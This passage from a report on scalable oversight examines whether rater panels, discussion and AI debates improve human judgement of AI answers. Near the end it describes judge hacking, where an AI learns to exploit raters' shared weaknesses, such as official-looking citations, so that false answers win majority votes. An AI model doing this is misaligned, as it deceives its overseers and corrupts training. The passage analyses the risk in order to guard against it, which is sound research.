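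Part of the success probably comes from the task, because the workers had the guidelines in front of them and a good argument could point to a rule that the other person could look up. Without shared material, raters have little to judge an argument by except how convincing it sounds. In pilot tests, Chen and colleagues found that arguments which cited the guidelines were more persuasive, and they rewrote the guidelines as five short rules with names that were easy to quote. A developer could do the same with a one-page sheet that defines the types of covenant, although in a sandwiching experiment such a sheet would count as forbidden help from experts.

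Both systems also save money by starting a discussion only when workers disagree. This is sensible when the first votes split, but a panel that shares a misconception will vote unanimously and never discuss the item.

### Disagreements that discussion can't settle

Schaekermann (2018) criticises earlier work on argument among online workers, including MicroTalk, for assuming that every disagreement can be resolved. Some disagreements can be resolved with a single message, because one worker has overlooked a word in the sentence or forgotten a rule and a partner can point this out. Others arise because the question is ambiguous. If a sentence reports that a writer spent every summer in Rome, two careful workers who know the guidelines by heart can still disagree about whether the writer lived there or visited, and further argument would not show which of them is right.

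The chat in Cicero lets workers end a discussion by indicating that they can't agree, and a panel of raters needs the same option. If a coordinator insists on a verdict, an unclear question gets a label that appears certain and is treated like any other in the training data. Recording the split and the reason for it is more useful. If the raters disagree about what the question means, the developer should reword it and ask again. If they understand it the same way but disagree about a fact that none of them can check, the item should go to an expert.

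## When someone in the group knows the answer, and when nobody does

Whether discussion improves a panel's verdict depends largely on whether one member knows the answer and can convince the others. On the covenant item, rater A comes close to knowing the answer and can explain the legal distinction by pointing to the deed. On another item, all five raters might be guessing. Researchers have studied both situations by having students, schoolchildren and members of the public solve problems or judge statements, but none of these experiments used AI answers.

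### How many correct members a group needs

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues described group decisions by how many members must initially hold an answer for the group to adopt it. Under the rule they call "truth wins", one correct member is enough, even if everyone else began with the same wrong answer. Under "truth-supported wins", the correct answer needs two supporters. Other groups follow their initial majority.

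These rules describe what groups do. A developer can't instruct a panel to follow "truth wins", because the panel would already have to know which member was right. To find out which rule fits, a researcher collects each member's answer privately, lets the group talk, and then compares the group's joint answer with the private ones.

The rules also predict that a group will match its best member under truth wins and its second-best member under truth-supported wins. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four people working alone on problems that required them to discover a hidden rule. The groups matched the second-best individual at finding the correct rule, as truth-supported wins predicts, but matched the best individual at rejecting implausible rules. This is likely because showing that a rule is wrong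 is easier than showing that it is right, since a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

How much support a correct answer needs before a group adopts it depends on its demonstrability, which is how well a correct member can show the others that it is right. *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks* (Laughlin and Ellis, 1986) sets conditions for demonstrability. Members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the correct member must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

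A well-known puzzle meets these conditions easily. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents. Someone who has worked out that it costs 5 cents can show why to anyone who can add. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, but with a 5-cent ball the bat costs $1.05 and the total is $1.10.

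The number of lifts in the Empire State Building is much harder to demonstrate. Someone who once read that there are 73 can only say they remember it, and the others can't tell whether the memory is correct.

The covenant item lies somewhere between the two. A's answer is easier to demonstrate if the raters have the sheet of definitions suggested earlier.

A group can't benefit from a good explanation if the person who has it keeps quiet. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that people who were the only ones in their group with the correct answer tended not to voice it if they lacked confidence. They also point out that few researchers have observed groups at work, so it is unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions.

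### A panel of knowers and guessers

To see how much the rule matters in a simple model, suppose each of five raters has a 20% chance of knowing the answer and otherwise guesses "right" or "wrong" with even odds. A rater working alone is then correct with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60. In this model, "truth wins" means that one rater who knows the answer always persuades the panel, and "truth-supported wins" means that it takes two. A panel with too few raters who know the answer takes a majority vote.

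| Knowers on the panel | Share of panels | Majority vote | Truth-supported wins | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 41% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Two | 20% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three or more | 6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All panels | 100% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Nearly all the advantage of the "truth wins" rule comes from panels with exactly one knower. In a majority vote, that person needs at least two of the four guessers to guess correctly, which happens 69% of the time. The "truth-supported wins" rule adds little because only a fifth of panels have exactly two knowers, and those panels already do well by voting. If a correct guesser could count as the second supporter, the rule's accuracy would rise to 0.81, so a lone knower benefits greatly from one such supporter.

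The gap is wider on a misleading item. If raters who aren't knowers are right only 30% of the time, solo accuracy falls to 0.44 and majority-vote accuracy to 0.39. Accuracy is 0.46 under truth-supported wins and still 0.73 under truth wins. Panels without a knower have an accuracy of only 0.16.

Under truth wins, one knower is enough, so a larger panel is better even on a misleading item, where extra votes make a majority worse. The chance of including a knower is 49% for a panel of three, 67% for a panel of five and 87% for a panel of nine.

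The model favours discussion by assuming that the knower always prevails and that nobody ever wins the panel over with a false argument. The size of the gain also depends on how common knowers are. If each rater has only a 5% chance of being one, 23% of five-person panels include a knower, and accuracy is 0.61 under truth wins, compared with 0.55 under a majority vote. A developer might not find that gain worth the time and effort of a discussion.

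### Whether the best argument or the most confident person wins

When a group adopts its correct member's answer, the others may have understood the argument or deferred to the person who sounded most certain. In a 1997 experiment, pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer. Of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong, seven adopted the wrong answer. Confidence alone evidently has some influence, even on problems with a clear solution.

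Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, separated the two explanations. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones, then read a printed argument from an earlier participant. The arguments contained no words signalling confidence or doubt, such as "obviously" or "I guess", and the students couldn't see or hear the person who had given them. Students with the wrong answer who read a correct argument changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. Students with the right answer who read an argument for the wrong one changed their minds in none of 35 cases.

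Their main puzzle was harder. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

Of 166 online participants who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% switched after reading this argument, and almost all of those who switched could then explain the solution. People who had been very sure of their wrong answer switched about as often as those who had been less sure. The researchers also altered the puzzle so that "can't tell" became correct, and showed participants the same argument, now invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by it. This suggests that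 people judged the logic and not just the wording.

Trouche and colleagues then had university students in Switzerland solve the Linda puzzle alone before discussing it in groups of three to five. The share of correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 analysed groups with a correct member adopted that member's answer, including five in which one person had to persuade several others who all agreed on a wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had initially been wrong.

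Eleven successes out of 11 is a small sample, so the true rate could be as low as about 72%. The researchers also left out one group that had a correct member but settled on "can't tell". Its members understood the logic but objected that a widowed person might count as neither married nor unmarried. A panel of raters could likewise disagree about an AI answer because of the question's wording.

### A wrong answer that is hard to refute

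"Truth wins" did not always hold in an experiment with 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member reached the right answer. On a third, only eight of 13 such groups did, and the most confident children often prevailed even when they were wrong.

In one version of that problem, a stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10. They reason that he lost €10 by buying back for €80 what he had sold for €70, cancelling his first gain. The children who got it right could add up the payments, but they may not have been able to explain what was wrong with the other argument. Trouche and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation that needs further testing.

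This matters for AI answers because the AI often supplies the opposing argument, so a rater who knows the right answer also has to explain what is wrong with the AI's reasoning. A coordinator could help by asking, "Where does the AI's explanation go wrong?"

Some problems require ideas that nobody in the group has. Trouche and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which children did worse after talking about a physics problem. Solving it required understanding the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, the rate at which something turns. The children who were wrong gave reasons that sounded sensible, and the others lacked the concept they needed to challenge them. Raters who have never studied law could be in the same position on many legal items.

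### Discussion in larger groups

*Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) tested whether correct answers also spread through crowds. At a science festival in 11 French towns, 1,958 people took part in 33 groups averaging nearly 60 people. They sat in a grid, worked on one problem in silence for five minutes, then talked with the people seated around them for ten minutes, writing down an answer every minute.

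Thirteen groups worked on the Linda puzzle or a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle. A majority answered correctly in two of these groups before the discussion and in all 13 afterwards. On the Linda puzzle, the share of correct answers rose from 12% to 84%. Because each person could talk to at most eight neighbours, people who had just learned the solution must have passed it on to others.

Every group in this study talked, so it can't show how people would have done with another ten minutes to think without talking. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, reports an earlier experiment with smaller groups, in which some participants could argue with their neighbours and others could only show them their answers. The correct answer spread through the groups that argued, but little or not at all through the groups that saw only answers.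 The two kinds of repeated voting differ in the same way, because raters see counts in one and reasons in the other.

The results for factual questions were weaker. Discussion improved the average answer in all six groups that estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building. When people estimated the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup, discussion nearly halved individuals' errors, from 96 goals to 52, but the group average improved in two groups and worsened in the other two. Most people had guessed far too few lifts, so an argument for a higher number moved nearly everyone in the right direction. Guesses about goals fell on both sides of the truth, and discussion mainly made the extreme guesses less extreme, but these had already cancelled out in the average.

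### When communication helps and when it hurts

Judging whether a statement is true is closer to a rater's job than solving a puzzle is. In *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025), 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh judged statements about politics and general knowledge, half of them true. Each student first privately stated how likely each statement was to be true. Groups of five then decided by majority vote. Some groups voted without contact, while others could first exchange text messages for up to three minutes, with almost no rules. Each member earned a dollar if the group's verdict was correct.

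Overall, chatting raised the groups' accuracy from 53% to 60%. The researchers then sorted the statements by how many people had leaned towards the correct answer at the start. They call this analysis exploratory because they couldn't know in advance which statements would be difficult.

| Statements | Single vote, no chat | Group verdict, no chat | Single vote, after chat | Group verdict, after chat |
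|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (over 60% leaned the right way) | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium (40–60%) | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard (under 40%) | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Communication doubled the groups' accuracy on hard statements but reduced it on easy ones, although individual votes improved on both. Burdea and Woon suggest that chatting may spread doubt and push groups towards guessing, but they note that this explanation doesn't fit the results for medium-difficulty statements very well.

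The table suggests another explanation. After a chat, a group's verdict was right about as often as a single member's vote because most groups had become unanimous, and five people who always vote together are no more accurate than one of them. Between 65% and 70% of group votes were unanimous after a chat, compared with 15–20% without one. Without a chat, combining separate votes raised accuracy from 77% to 92% on easy statements and lowered it from 33% to 22% on hard ones. Groups that chatted therefore lost the benefit on easy statements but avoided the harm on hard ones. The improvement in individual votes was an additional effect.

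The effect varied widely between statements. Every group that chatted about the claim that Rome hosted the first modern Summer Olympics, in 1896, correctly rejected it, possibly because someone remembered Athens and the others recognised the answer. Fact-checkers had rated true a claim that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks on gun sales, but every group that chatted about it got it wrong, perhaps because nobody can prove a polling figure from memory and 90% sounds too high.

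Many chats contained no argument. In one, about the false statement that the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States had risen since 2007, four people each reported answering "true" and said nothing else.

The 44% accuracy on hard statements is twice that of separate voting, but it is also a warning for developers because it is worse than a coin toss.

### Groups in which nobody begins with the right answer

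"Truth wins" applies only to panels in which someone knows the answer. In the model, panels in which nobody knows it are right half the time on ordinary items, but evidence from teaching suggests that they can sometimes do better.

In peer instruction, a teaching method that the physicist Eric Mazur popularised, students vote on a question, discuss it with their neighbours and vote again. Scores usually rise on the second vote. Tullis and Goldstone cite introductory computing courses in which students did better after discussion on 70 of 71 questions. Students may be learning from the discussion, or they may be copying whoever seems to know the answer.

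Smith, Wood and colleagues (2009), in *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions*, tried to tell these apart in a genetics course with 350 students. After the second vote on each of 16 questions, students answered a matched question alone. It tested the same concept in a different setting, so a copied answer would not help.

| Questions | First vote | After discussion | Matched question, alone |
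|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 pairs | 52% | 68% | 73% |
| Difficult pairs | 16% | 32% | 54% |

Of the students who were wrong at first, 42% gave the right answer after discussion, and 77% of those also got the matched question right. Bruff (2009), in *Article: Smith et al. (2009)*, considers this fairly convincing evidence that students really learned. The averages imply that discussion also led about 4% of the class to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

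The researchers also concluded that discussion improves understanding even when nobody in the group originally knows the answer. One piece of evidence is that 44% of the students who were wrong both before and after discussion got the matched question right, while guessing among four options would give 25%. These students can't have copied the right answer from a neighbour, at least not in time for the second vote. Scheffer adds in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al.* that some groups in which no one had been right at first reached the correct answer together.

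The difficult questions support the same conclusion, though less strongly than they seem to. Suppose the students formed random groups of three. With 16% right on the first vote, about 59% of groups would have had no correct member, leaving 41% of students in a group where someone had the correct answer. The students scored higher than that on the matched questions, at 54%. But if every student in the 41% learned the answer and a quarter of the others guessed correctly, the score would be about 56%, with no learning in the groups that began without a correct member. That explanation is not very plausible, because only 32% of students were right straight after the discussion. If the other 68% had only guessed on the matched question, the score would have been at most 49%, below the actual 54%.

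Other explanations are harder to rule out:

- **Practice.** Students may do better on a second question simply because they have just thought about the topic. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Bruff suggests comparing students who discuss the first question with others who spend the same time thinking alone, which this study didn't do.
- **Elimination.** A student who learns only that one of four options is wrong has a 33% chance of guessing correctly among the rest, and ruling out two raises it to 50%. This is a real gain, but well short of understanding.
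- **Selection.** The researchers sorted the pairs by scores on the first question. A score of 16% is below chance, so something in those questions was drawing students to a wrong answer. The matched question had a different story and may not have contained the same trap, in which case scores would have risen even without discussion.

The experiments by Trouche and colleagues provide a stricter test, because a group's answer counted only if it came with a valid reason. Three of the 11 adult groups without a correct member solved the Linda puzzle, although everyone in them had started with the same wrong answer. Among the schoolchildren, nine of 37 such groups succeeded, but the success rate varied greatly by problem. Six of 14 groups worked out how many books are on a shelf if one book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right, while only one of 17 worked out how long a flock of birds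 takes to circle a mountain. Perhaps one member of a successful group solved the problem during the discussion and then convinced the others.

In all these cases, the group had what it needed to find the answer. The genetics students were taking a course on the subject, and the puzzles required only arithmetic or logic. Scheffer points out that the genetics study used conceptual questions rather than purely factual ones. Discussion can give members facts they lack only if others in the group know them, as in a hidden profile, where the facts are scattered among the members.

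Discussion seems to work when members share an aim but disagree about something, according to *Reasoning and Argumentation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A panel that starts out unanimous has little reason to look for an error, whether or not any member knows the answer.

### Telling a knower from a lucky guesser

In the model, 60% of raters vote correctly but only 20% know the answer, so two out of three correct votes are lucky guesses. A lucky guess counts as much as knowledge in a vote but far less in a discussion, because the guesser can't explain the answer and has no reason to defend it. A developer who treats every correct first vote as a sign of knowledge will therefore expect too much from discussion.

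One way to tell the two apart is to ask for a reason. Trouche and colleagues did this with the Linda puzzle, and nine of the 28 online participants who correctly answered "yes" gave an invalid reason. On the covenant item, a rater who knows the answer might accept the AI's response because the clause forbids smaller lots, while one who doesn't might accept it because "negative" sounds right for something that annoys owners.

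Raters should write their reasons before any discussion, because afterwards they can all repeat what A told them. Even before discussion, a rater can copy a reason from the AI's explanation. Someone who understands the subject also has to mark the reasons, so this check is practical mainly on test items that an expert has already judged.

Matched follow-up items are easier to mark and harder to fake. If a rater in the model gets one item right, the chance that they are a knower is one in three. That chance rises to one in two if they also get one matched item right, and to four in five if they get three matched items right.

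The correct verdicts should differ between the matched items. Trouche and colleagues gave their students two new puzzles after the discussion, one whose answer was "yes" and one whose answer was "can't tell", so that nobody could pass by repeating "yes". Only 31 of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer solved both. Many of the rest had probably gone along with a correct verdict without fully understanding it. For the covenant item, a developer could add a clause requiring owners to repair a boundary wall and have the AI call it a negative covenant. A rater who accepts every confident answer would get this item wrong.

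Matched pairs also let the developer estimate how many raters are knowers, even on misleading items. Let a be the share of raters who get a single item right and b the share who get both items in a pair right. If knowers are always right, and the others are equally likely to be right on each item and guess separately, the share of knowers is:

k = (b − a²) / (1 − 2a + b)

Suppose 44% of raters get each of two items right. If 27% get both right, about 20% of raters know the answers, and a discussion has a fair chance of finding them. If only 19% get both right, which is what guessing alone would produce, the estimated share of raters who know the answers is close to zero, and the items should go to an expert.

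## Experiments with people judging AI answers and arguments

Nearly all the experiments described so far studied people working without AI. Carro and colleagues had lay people judge arguments written by an AI model, which is much closer to what a developer's panel would do. They kept data from 507 of the roughly 690 people they recruited online, although their results tables add up to only 493. They told participants not to look anything up.

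### The statements and the AI debates

The statements covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between two general statements about one topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, such as the earlier pair about passenger flights in the 1970s, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

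The researchers wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will find it hard to believe that the United States banned them. Participants' specific answers matched their general beliefs 67% of the time. The researchers also kept the two general beliefs roughly balanced by removing responses at random where one belief was too common. The accuracy figures therefore describe a crowd in which nearly half the people start out misinformed, and they would change with a different mix of beliefs.

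Most participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each copy defended one of the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words. On supersonic flight, one copy pointed out that Concorde, a British-French airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. After the debate, participants again chose a statement and rated their confidence.

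Eighty participants instead questioned a single AI system that the researchers had assigned to defend either the true or the false statement.

| What participants did | People | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI system | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Read an AI debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Read an AI debate, with a discussion to follow | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56 | 66 |

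Of the 92 people in the second row, 19 switched to the correct statement and four to the wrong one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gain in the third row could be due to chance. Another 89 people read a debate and then judged a different statement on the same topic, much like the matched questions in the genetics course. They were right 58% of the time, about as often as people who judged the debated statement itself, but with so few people this result could also come from guessing.

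Questioning one AI system made people 16 points more confident but no more accurate. A rater who sees an AI answer with the AI's own explanation is in a similar position, and all five members of a panel would have heard only one side. Debate gives raters the opposing case, but earlier experiments tested it with single judges. In one of these, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judges couldn't see the text that the AI systems were arguing about.

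### Whether voting did best

Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the largest gains of any method that used several judges. But none of their participants voted as a member of a panel. After collecting the data, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted as votes the private answers they had given before any discussion. These people came from the two debate experiments in the table and from a third, in which 105 people then discussed the statements with two AI models.

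| Rule | Groups correct before the debate | Groups correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

Both rules gained 19.4 percentage points. This gain compares the same groups before and after they read the debate, so it measures the effect of the debate and gives little evidence on whether three votes are better than one.

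Voting also makes such an effect look larger. In the three experiments taken together, individual accuracy rose from 48.5% before the debate to 58.6% after it. If errors were independent, the accuracy of a majority of three would rise from 47.8% to 62.8%, so a 10-point gain for individuals would become a 15-point gain for groups without any extra learning. This follows from Condorcet's theorem, because majority voting lowers accuracy when individuals are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time.

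The benefit of voting is the difference between groups and individuals at the same stage. After the debate, groups scored 62.5% and individuals 58.6%, a difference of about four points. This is approximate because the individual figure includes about a hundred people who weren't in any of the groups. With only 72 groups, the margin of error on the group figure is about 11 points either way, so the true benefit could be zero or considerably larger than four points. The 127 people who were about to start a discussion had already reached 63.0% individually, slightly more than the majority votes. The voting groups gained more than these people did because they started from a lower level.

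There is even less evidence that weighting by confidence helped. The weighted vote and the simple majority differ by a net two groups out of 72, both before and after the debate. In a group of three, one person can outweigh the other two only by being more confident than both combined. With average confidence at 68 after the debate, that can't have happened often. A difference of two groups is too small to justify choosing a weighted vote over a simple majority.

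### Panels that start with the wrong belief

The average of 62.5% combines groups with very different results. The next table separates individuals by their general belief, and groups by the belief that at least two of their three members held. The figures for individuals pool the three experiments.

| General belief at the start | Individuals before | Individuals after | Majority votes before | Majority votes after |
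|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65% | 70% | 67% | 83% |
| Wrong | 28% | 44% | 19% | 42% |

People who began with the wrong belief gained more from the debate, partly because they had more to learn, but their final accuracy was still below 50%. Combining their votes didn't help, since groups with a misinformed majority were right in 15 of 36 cases (42%). Where most members had the correct belief, the vote was right in 30 of 36 cases (83%), compared with an individual rate of 70%. Ordinary and misleading items showed the same pattern, but here people had just read both sides of the argument. Each row contains only 36 groups, and none of the gains within a row is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

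The overall accuracy of the vote depends on the share of groups with a misinformed majority. The researchers used equal numbers of groups with and without one. If three-quarters of the groups had a misinformed majority, the same accuracy rates for each kind of group would give an overall accuracy of 52%. A developer using these results would therefore need to know how many of the raters share a misconception about the subject.

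### Discussion after the debate

The 127 people in the discussion experiment joined the short text chats described earlier, in groups of two to four with one of the researchers as coordinator. They didn't have to agree, and each person answered privately before and after the chat.

The discussion had almost no effect on accuracy. Before it, 80 of the 127 people were right (63.0%), and afterwards 79 were (62.2%). Seven people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, six switched from wrong to correct, and the other 114 didn't change. A rough calculation that assumes these people are independent gives a range for the true effect from a drop of six percentage points to a rise of five. Accuracy stayed at 48% among people with the wrong general belief and went from 73% to 71% among those with the correct one.

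Carro and colleagues don't break the results down by how many members of each chat were right beforehand, so it is unclear how often a single correct member faced a wrong majority, or whether such members persuaded anyone. They can't have persuaded many people, since only six corrected their answers.

One likely reason is that everyone in a chat had read the same debate, so members had few new facts to offer each other. The statements were also hard to prove. Someone who remembers Concorde can say so, but can't prove that the United States banned its flights without looking it up. In this respect, judging the statements was more like estimating the number of lifts in the Empire State Building than working out the price of a bat and a ball. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about items where a rater can point to the text of a deed.

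It also can't show whether discussion is better than voting. A fair test would compare the majority of each chat's private answers before the discussion with the majority afterwards, but the published results cover only individuals.

Average confidence, however, rose from 65.8 to 71.1 during the discussions. Before the discussions, more confident answers were more likely to be correct. Among people who had read a debate, about 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 85, which made up 28% of the total. Developers should set a confidence cut-off using answers from the same stage as the verdicts they will apply it to. If they set it using answers from before a discussion and apply it to answers given afterwards, more answers will pass even though no more of them are right.

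### Raters who defer to the AI

People have no reason to trust an AI system that defends a false statement half the time. But in ordinary use, AI answers are right more often than not, so a rater who doesn't know the subject may simply accept them. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) looked for this strategy in the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' study. In that study, people working with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant did alone.

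On the exam questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. They were most accurate when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant, and that this explains some of the reported benefit. The pattern doesn't prove this, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in the reading task, where people had five minutes for a long story and would rarely have known the answer themselves.

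Deferring to the AI can look like successful oversight. Suppose a rater knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts whatever the AI says on the rest, and the AI is right 75% of the time. The rater's verdicts are then correct on 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 80%, of the questions. That beats the AI alone, but the rater catches mistakes only on questions they could have answered without help, and so would catch none on questions that no lay rater can answer.

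The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested whether research could make up for missing knowledge. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability for each option, read an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and revised their probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving their final probabilities. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Everyone knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

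Participants without the suggestions got 74% of the questions right, and those with them got 73%. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer, so researching each question for 20 minutes did not make them more accurate. In a smaller preliminary study with a weaker model, people who chatted freely with the AI scored 69%, while the AI alone scored 75%.

Doing the research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Judging by their written explanations, this may be because many looked for evidence against the answer, found none, and took that as support. One participant who couldn't follow the legal material wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts who reviewed the 12 questions that the AI got wrong judged only 39% of its research suggestions likely to lead a lay person towards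 the right answer.

All participants had recorded an opinion before they saw the AI's answer, as a panel would in a private first vote. This didn't protect them from the AI's influence, probably because they knew little to begin with. On average, their first estimates gave the correct option only slightly more than an even chance. Committing to an answer early helps only raters who already know something about the question.

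### A panel of deferring raters

Recchia and colleagues studied individuals, but we can calculate how a panel of such people would vote. Suppose five raters each know the answer to 20% of items, independently of one another, and otherwise accept the AI's answer, which is again right 75% of the time. All five accept every correct answer, because those who know the answer agree with the AI and the rest defer to it. When the AI is wrong, only the raters who know the answer object, so a majority vote rejects the AI's answer only if at least three raters know the right one.

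| Procedure | Wrong AI answers caught | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0% | 75% |
| One rater | 20% | 80% |
| Majority vote of five | 6% | 76% |
| Discussion in which one knower persuades everyone | 67% | 92% |

The vote of five raters is less accurate than one rater picked at random. Raters who defer to the AI all support its answer, so they outvote a rater who knows the correct answer whenever the AI is wrong. As the panel grows, its verdicts match the AI's answers more often. A third of the wrong answers would get all five votes. Training the AI on these verdicts would reward its existing mistakes.

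Like the earlier model, the last row assumes that a rater who knows the answer always wins the discussion, so 92% is an upper limit. The discussions that followed the AI debates were far less successful. In this model, rejecting an answer after a single objection would also give 92%, because raters who defer never object by mistake. Real raters do object by mistake, so a single objection is a better reason to ask an expert than to reject the answer.

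A developer can check for deference by comparing the panel with a rule that accepts every answer. Recchia and colleagues recommend this comparison for any oversight method. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a panel that scores 76% has added almost nothing, even though it does much better than a coin toss.

### How closely separate raters agree

Even without known answers, a developer can measure whether raters agree with one another. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. They collected answers based on documents from a search system. People wrote half of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the other half. They had 420 online raters compare the answers in pairs. Five raters judged each of the 1,352 pairs on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow, which covered more aspects of the topic and which was better overall.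 This produced 47,320 judgements, at about $0.06 each.

Agreement between raters averaged 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. If raters had chosen between two equally popular options, an alpha of 0.19 would mean two people agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

A panel can still be useful when agreement between individuals is low. If raters made independent errors, 60% agreement would be consistent with each being right about 72% of the time, and a majority of five would then be right about 86% of the time. But the same agreement could also come from raters who share a taste for one style of answer, and alpha can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

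Gienapp and colleagues raised the average to 0.41 by removing roughly the least competent quarter of raters, and to 0.48 by also leaving out about a fifth of the pairs, mostly ones without a majority. Some of this improvement follows from the method itself. Like Dawid and Skene's method, their program estimates competence without known answers, so removing low-scoring raters tends to remove people who disagree with the others. Leaving out pairs without a clear majority also tends to remove disagreement.

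The researchers had good reason to think the disagreement came from the pairs as well as the raters. When three of them judged 30 of the difficult pairs, they couldn't agree reliably either. They chose the neutral option more often than the paid raters, who tended to avoid it and so turned near-ties into disagreements. If a developer makes raters choose between two equally good answers, their votes will look like conflicting opinions but will be mostly noise.

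Raters also agreed more when comparing two answers than when scoring one. When they scored single answers on a four-point scale, agreement was only 0.21, even after the researchers had removed the weakest raters. The equivalent figure for pairs was 0.41. This favours pairs for questions of quality, but the developer can't learn from a comparison whether the better answer is true, since both could be false.

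The researchers left factual accuracy out of these figures because raters would have had to compare each answer closely with its sources. Raters generally preferred the AI's answers, giving them an average grade of 4.1 out of 6, compared with 3.0 for answers written by people. Clear structure and broad coverage may well deserve a better grade, but a false answer can share these surface cues.

### Juries and an AI that exploits its judges

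The AI systems in these experiments didn't learn from their judges. During training, an AI system can learn which arguments persuade raters, including arguments for false answers. Researchers call this judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the theoretical paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest AI debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. This argument depends on jurors making different errors, because adding jurors who all share a bias gives no protection.

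Suppose, for example, that a false answer normally has a 30% chance of convincing a rater, but citing an official-looking document raises this to 90% for raters susceptible to that trick. If only one member of a three-person panel is susceptible, the false answer with the citation wins a majority 47% of the time. If all three are, it wins 97% of the time, which makes the panel easier to fool than a single susceptible rater.

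Choosing raters with different weaknesses makes the jury safer only if the AI can't easily exploit several of those weaknesses in the same answer. Suppose one rater trusts official documents, another trusts precise figures and the third trusts technical vocabulary. An answer that uses only one of these tricks has a 47% chance of winning the vote, but the chance returns to 97% if the answer uses all three.

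A developer usually draws each panel from a larger pool of raters, so the important factor is how common a weakness is in the pool. The table uses the same acceptance rates of 30% and 90%.

| Raters susceptible to the trick | One rater accepts the false answer | Majority of three accepts | Majority of nine accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the pool | 42% | 38% | 31% |
| 60% of the pool | 66% | 73% | 84% |

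If one-third of the raters in the pool are susceptible, the average chance of accepting the false answer is exactly 50%, and panel size makes no difference. Larger panels offer more protection below that share and less above it. Training with a majority vote would therefore discourage tricks that fool a few people, but it would reward tricks that fool many people more strongly than training with a single rater would.

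The human experiments by Carro and colleagues are consistent with the concern about shared errors: majority votes mostly failed when at least two of the three members began with the same wrong belief. The experiments don't test whether a jury can withstand judge hacking, because the researchers didn't train the debaters to win or tell them what the participants believed, and someone always argued for the true statement. An AI system trained on thousands of verdicts would have far more information about what its raters tend to get wrong than these debaters did.

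## Panels that include AI raters

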